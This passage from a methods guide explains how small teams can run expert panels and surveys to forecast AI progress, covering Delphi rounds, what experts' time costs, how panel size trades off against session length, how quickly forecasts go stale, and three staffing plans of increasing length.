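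In one example, experts estimated the density of a coral-eating starfish on a reef. Their average fell from 10.16 before discussion to 0.32 after it, and the true figure was 0.14. Only three experts changed their answers, and nearly all of the improvement came from one of them. Everyone else's first best guess was 0.50 or less, so the median would have been 0.50 or less without any discussion. Talking to outliers is worthwhile, but in this case a phone call to the one outlier might have helped as much as a second round.

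Hemming and colleagues recommend holding back background data until after the first estimates, so that experts don't anchor on the team's figures. For AI forecasts, sending the indicator sheet first seems better, because experts who rely on memory may use figures that are a year old. Showing uncertain figures as ranges should reduce anchoring.

Preparation takes from two weeks to four months, depending on how clearly the team has defined its questions, and collecting the answers takes another two to six weeks. A team that already knows what it wants to ask can finish in about a month. It can also use a published procedure instead of designing its own. *Review of SEE guidelines* lists several, including a Delphi procedure from the European Food Safety Authority.

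### What experts' time costs

LEAP pays experts about $167 for a typical 44-minute survey, or $228 an hour. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,071,000 over two years to create the panel. Paying 250 experts every month for two years would use about $1 million of the grant and leave almost nothing for staff, but Murphy and colleagues also name a second funder.

The OECD offered experienced computer scientists €800 to complete a long survey about what AI can do, and graduate students €250. Baret and colleagues describe an experiment with 44 experienced researchers who had answered a first email. More than half of those offered only the money completed the survey, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship of a report. But respondents most often said they took part because the subject interested them.

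Even a small panel needed far more time and money than the OECD had expected, and the project began to rely more on published test results. Experts now mainly help choose and interpret those results. A small team can likewise save money by not asking experts for anything it can look up.

Amateur forecasters are much cheaper. The Good Judgment Project gave its volunteers gift certificates worth up to $250 for a season of nine or ten months. Volunteers reported spending about four hours a week on forecasting, so they received less than $2 an hour. But amateurs are no substitute when a forecast needs someone who has trained a large model.

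Workshops are at the expensive end of the scale. Gruetzemacher cites a rule of thumb of four half-days with 20 experts, which the researcher List based on six case studies of scenario network mapping. In this method, experts think of several hundred possible developments, and the organisers connect the 30 to 50 most plausible into a network. If a half-day lasts four hours, the workshops take 320 expert hours. They would cost about $73,000 at LEAP's rate, before travel, and wouldn't produce a probability.

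Staff time is easy to underestimate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used four facilitators for a Delphi study with 15 participants. Hemming and colleagues list four roles: a coordinator, a facilitator, an analyst and the person who needs the forecast. One person can fill all four if they have enough time and no conflict of interest.

### Sixty hours, three ways

The formula for the error of a panel's average shows when longer sessions are worthwhile. The table assumes no bias, a correlation of 0.3 between experts' errors, and an error variance of 1 for an expert who spends one hour. In the last two columns, the variance falls to 0.8 after three hours and 0.7 after six. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI forecasts.

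| Panel | Extra time doesn't help | Extra time reduces all errors | Extra time reduces only individual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people, 1 hour each | 0.312 | 0.312 | 0.312 |
| 20 people, 3 hours each | 0.335 | 0.268 | 0.325 |
| 10 people, 6 hours each | 0.370 | 0.259 | 0.340 |

The largest panel has the smallest error if extra time doesn't help, but the smallest panel does if extra time reduces all errors in proportion. To match a panel of 60, a panel of 20 needs its variance to fall by only 7%, and a panel of ten needs it to fall by 16%.

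The last column shows that longer sessions are not always worth the extra time. Here the sessions reduce only the part of the variance that differs between experts, and the shared part stays at 0.3. The 60 people still do best, because averaging already removes most individual errors. Longer sessions are worthwhile when they reduce the errors that experts share.

Experts who spend another two hours thinking alone will probably correct mostly individual mistakes, such as a misread question. Errors that the whole panel shares are more likely to shrink if the panel learns something new, such as a recent test result or a company researcher's account of what AI agents still fail to do. The team should therefore use the extra hours for interviews, recent data and an exchange of reasons. Discussion can also spread one person's mistake to everybody, so the facilitator should ask for evidence as well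 as opinions.

Recruitment is another reason to choose a small panel. Of the 170 experienced researchers the OECD approached, 18 completed its survey. At that rate, the team would have to approach about 570 people to get 60, but only about 95 to get ten. If each person needs 20 minutes to read the instructions, 60 people would spend 20 of the 60 hours reading them, while ten people would spend just over three.

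The difference in accuracy is modest either way. Even when extra time reduces all errors, the typical error of ten people is only 9% smaller than that of 60, so a team that has 60 experts ready to answer has little reason to turn 50 of them away.

### Forecasts that age before publication

METR's latest estimate is that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by about 5% in a week, 78% in three months and tenfold in a year. A yearlong project could therefore publish answers from experts who had never seen the systems its readers were using.

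The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, worked with 20 experts on its scenarios, *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from August 2024 to April 2025. After the main feedback sessions in November, the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that narrowed the American lead. The centre revised its scenarios and added a new ending to one of them, but did not hold another structured round of feedback on the latest events. It concluded that even one or two months can substantially change where AI seems to be heading.

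The LEAP panel was built for speed, but the forecasts from its first survey, sent out in June 2025, were about five months old when the paper on its first three surveys came out on 10 November. Some of that time went into analysing the hundreds of thousands of words experts wrote to explain their answers. A small team can publish the forecasts first and its analysis of the explanations later.

Delay also costs readers time to prepare. If an event is two years away, a three-month project uses up an eighth of the warning.

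Some forecasts go out of date faster than others, so the team should set a review date for each target. A forecast for a single benchmark can become useless when one new model comes out, while a forecast for the share of working hours that involve AI may last a year. One possible rule is to review a forecast when its main indicator has doubled, or as soon as a result falls outside the experts' range.

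A final check with the experts a week before publication is the cheapest way to avoid publishing outdated forecasts. The team sends each expert her last answer with two or three new facts and asks whether she wants to change it. Between checks, an AI system can update the forecasts on short-term questions for a few dollars per question.

### Three plans

The hours below are estimates for a team that already knows the subject and has three main targets. Interview and panel fees are based on LEAP's rate of $228 an hour. Survey payments in the yearlong plan are $50 per person, the amount Grace and colleagues offered in 2023.

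| | One week | Three months | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and testing targets | 5 | 25 | 80 |
| Indicators and trends | 12 | 35 | 160 |
| Technology mining | 0 | 25 | 60 |
| Published surveys and AI forecasts | 8 | 15 | 80 |
| Recruiting experts | 0 | 30 | 150 |
| Interviews | 8 | 45 | 60 |
| Panel rounds | 0 | 50 | 240 |
| New survey of AI researchers | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Combining, checking and writing | 7 | 50 | 370 |
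| **Total staff hours** | **40** | **275** | **1,400** |
| **Expert hours** | **4** | **60** | **220** |
| **Expert fees** | **$900** | **$14,000** | **$45,000** |

In each of the three plans, staff would cost more than the experts, even at only $60 an hour. None of the plans includes mapping workshops, which would take more expert time than the entire yearlong plan.

An analyst with one week has to use experts she already knows, because strangers rarely answer in time and even willing experts may need a reminder. She spends the first day on the targets and the next day and a half on the indicator sheet and trend lines. She then collects published forecasts, asks two or three AI systems for theirs and interviews four experts for an hour each.

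This plan leaves out technology mining, a new survey and any exchange between experts. Four experts are too few to give a stable median, so the team should take its headline figure from the trend and use the interviews to find reasons it might be wrong. The analyst could write: "Recent trends point to 2029. Three of the four experts we interviewed expect it later, mainly because agents still fail at long experiments." She shouldn't write that experts expect 2029, or present the four as representative of the profession.

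With **three months**, the team recruits 12 experts from two or three communities, which leaves ten if two drop out. Each expert gives five hours: one for an interview, one for the first estimates, one and a half for a group discussion, one for the second estimates and half an hour for the final check. At the pace of LEAP's surveys, an hour is enough for the three main targets and about four short-term questions.

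The team spends the first five weeks on recruitment, the indicator sheet, three days of technology mining and the interviews. It spends the next five on the two rounds and the discussion, and the last two on the final check and the writing. It uses published surveys for any statement about the whole profession. It has no time to score its experts or weight them differently.

At the end, the team can report a median and a range, say what kind of panel they came from, give the panel's reasons, and show how much discussion changed the answers. It can't say how accurate the panel is, because almost none of the questions will have outcomes yet. This seems the best of the three plans for most small teams, since the shorter plan can't include a step where experts exchange reasons, and the longer plan mainly adds a record of accuracy.

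A team with **one year** starts with the three-month plan, but uses 15 experts and adds an hour of training. It publishes the first forecast as soon as it is ready. Every three months after that, the panel spends two hours updating its forecasts for the main targets and answering 12 new short-term questions. In total, the 15 experts spend 12 hours each, or 180 hours.

The other 40 expert hours go to a half-hour survey of 80 randomly chosen AI researchers. If 15% of people respond, as in the 2023 survey, the team will need to invite about 530. The margin of error will be about 11 percentage points, not counting any bias from people who don't answer. A team that can use a recent published survey should skip running its own and save 200 staff hours.

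By the end of the year, the first two sets of short-term questions should have outcomes. The team can then report Brier scores for the panel, the trend lines and the AI systems on about 24 questions, and check whether the experts did better than the other two. With so few questions, only a large difference in scores would be good evidence that one forecasts better than another. The team could report how well its panel forecast AI progress a few months ahead in 2027, but should add that nobody yet knows how well it forecasts 2035.
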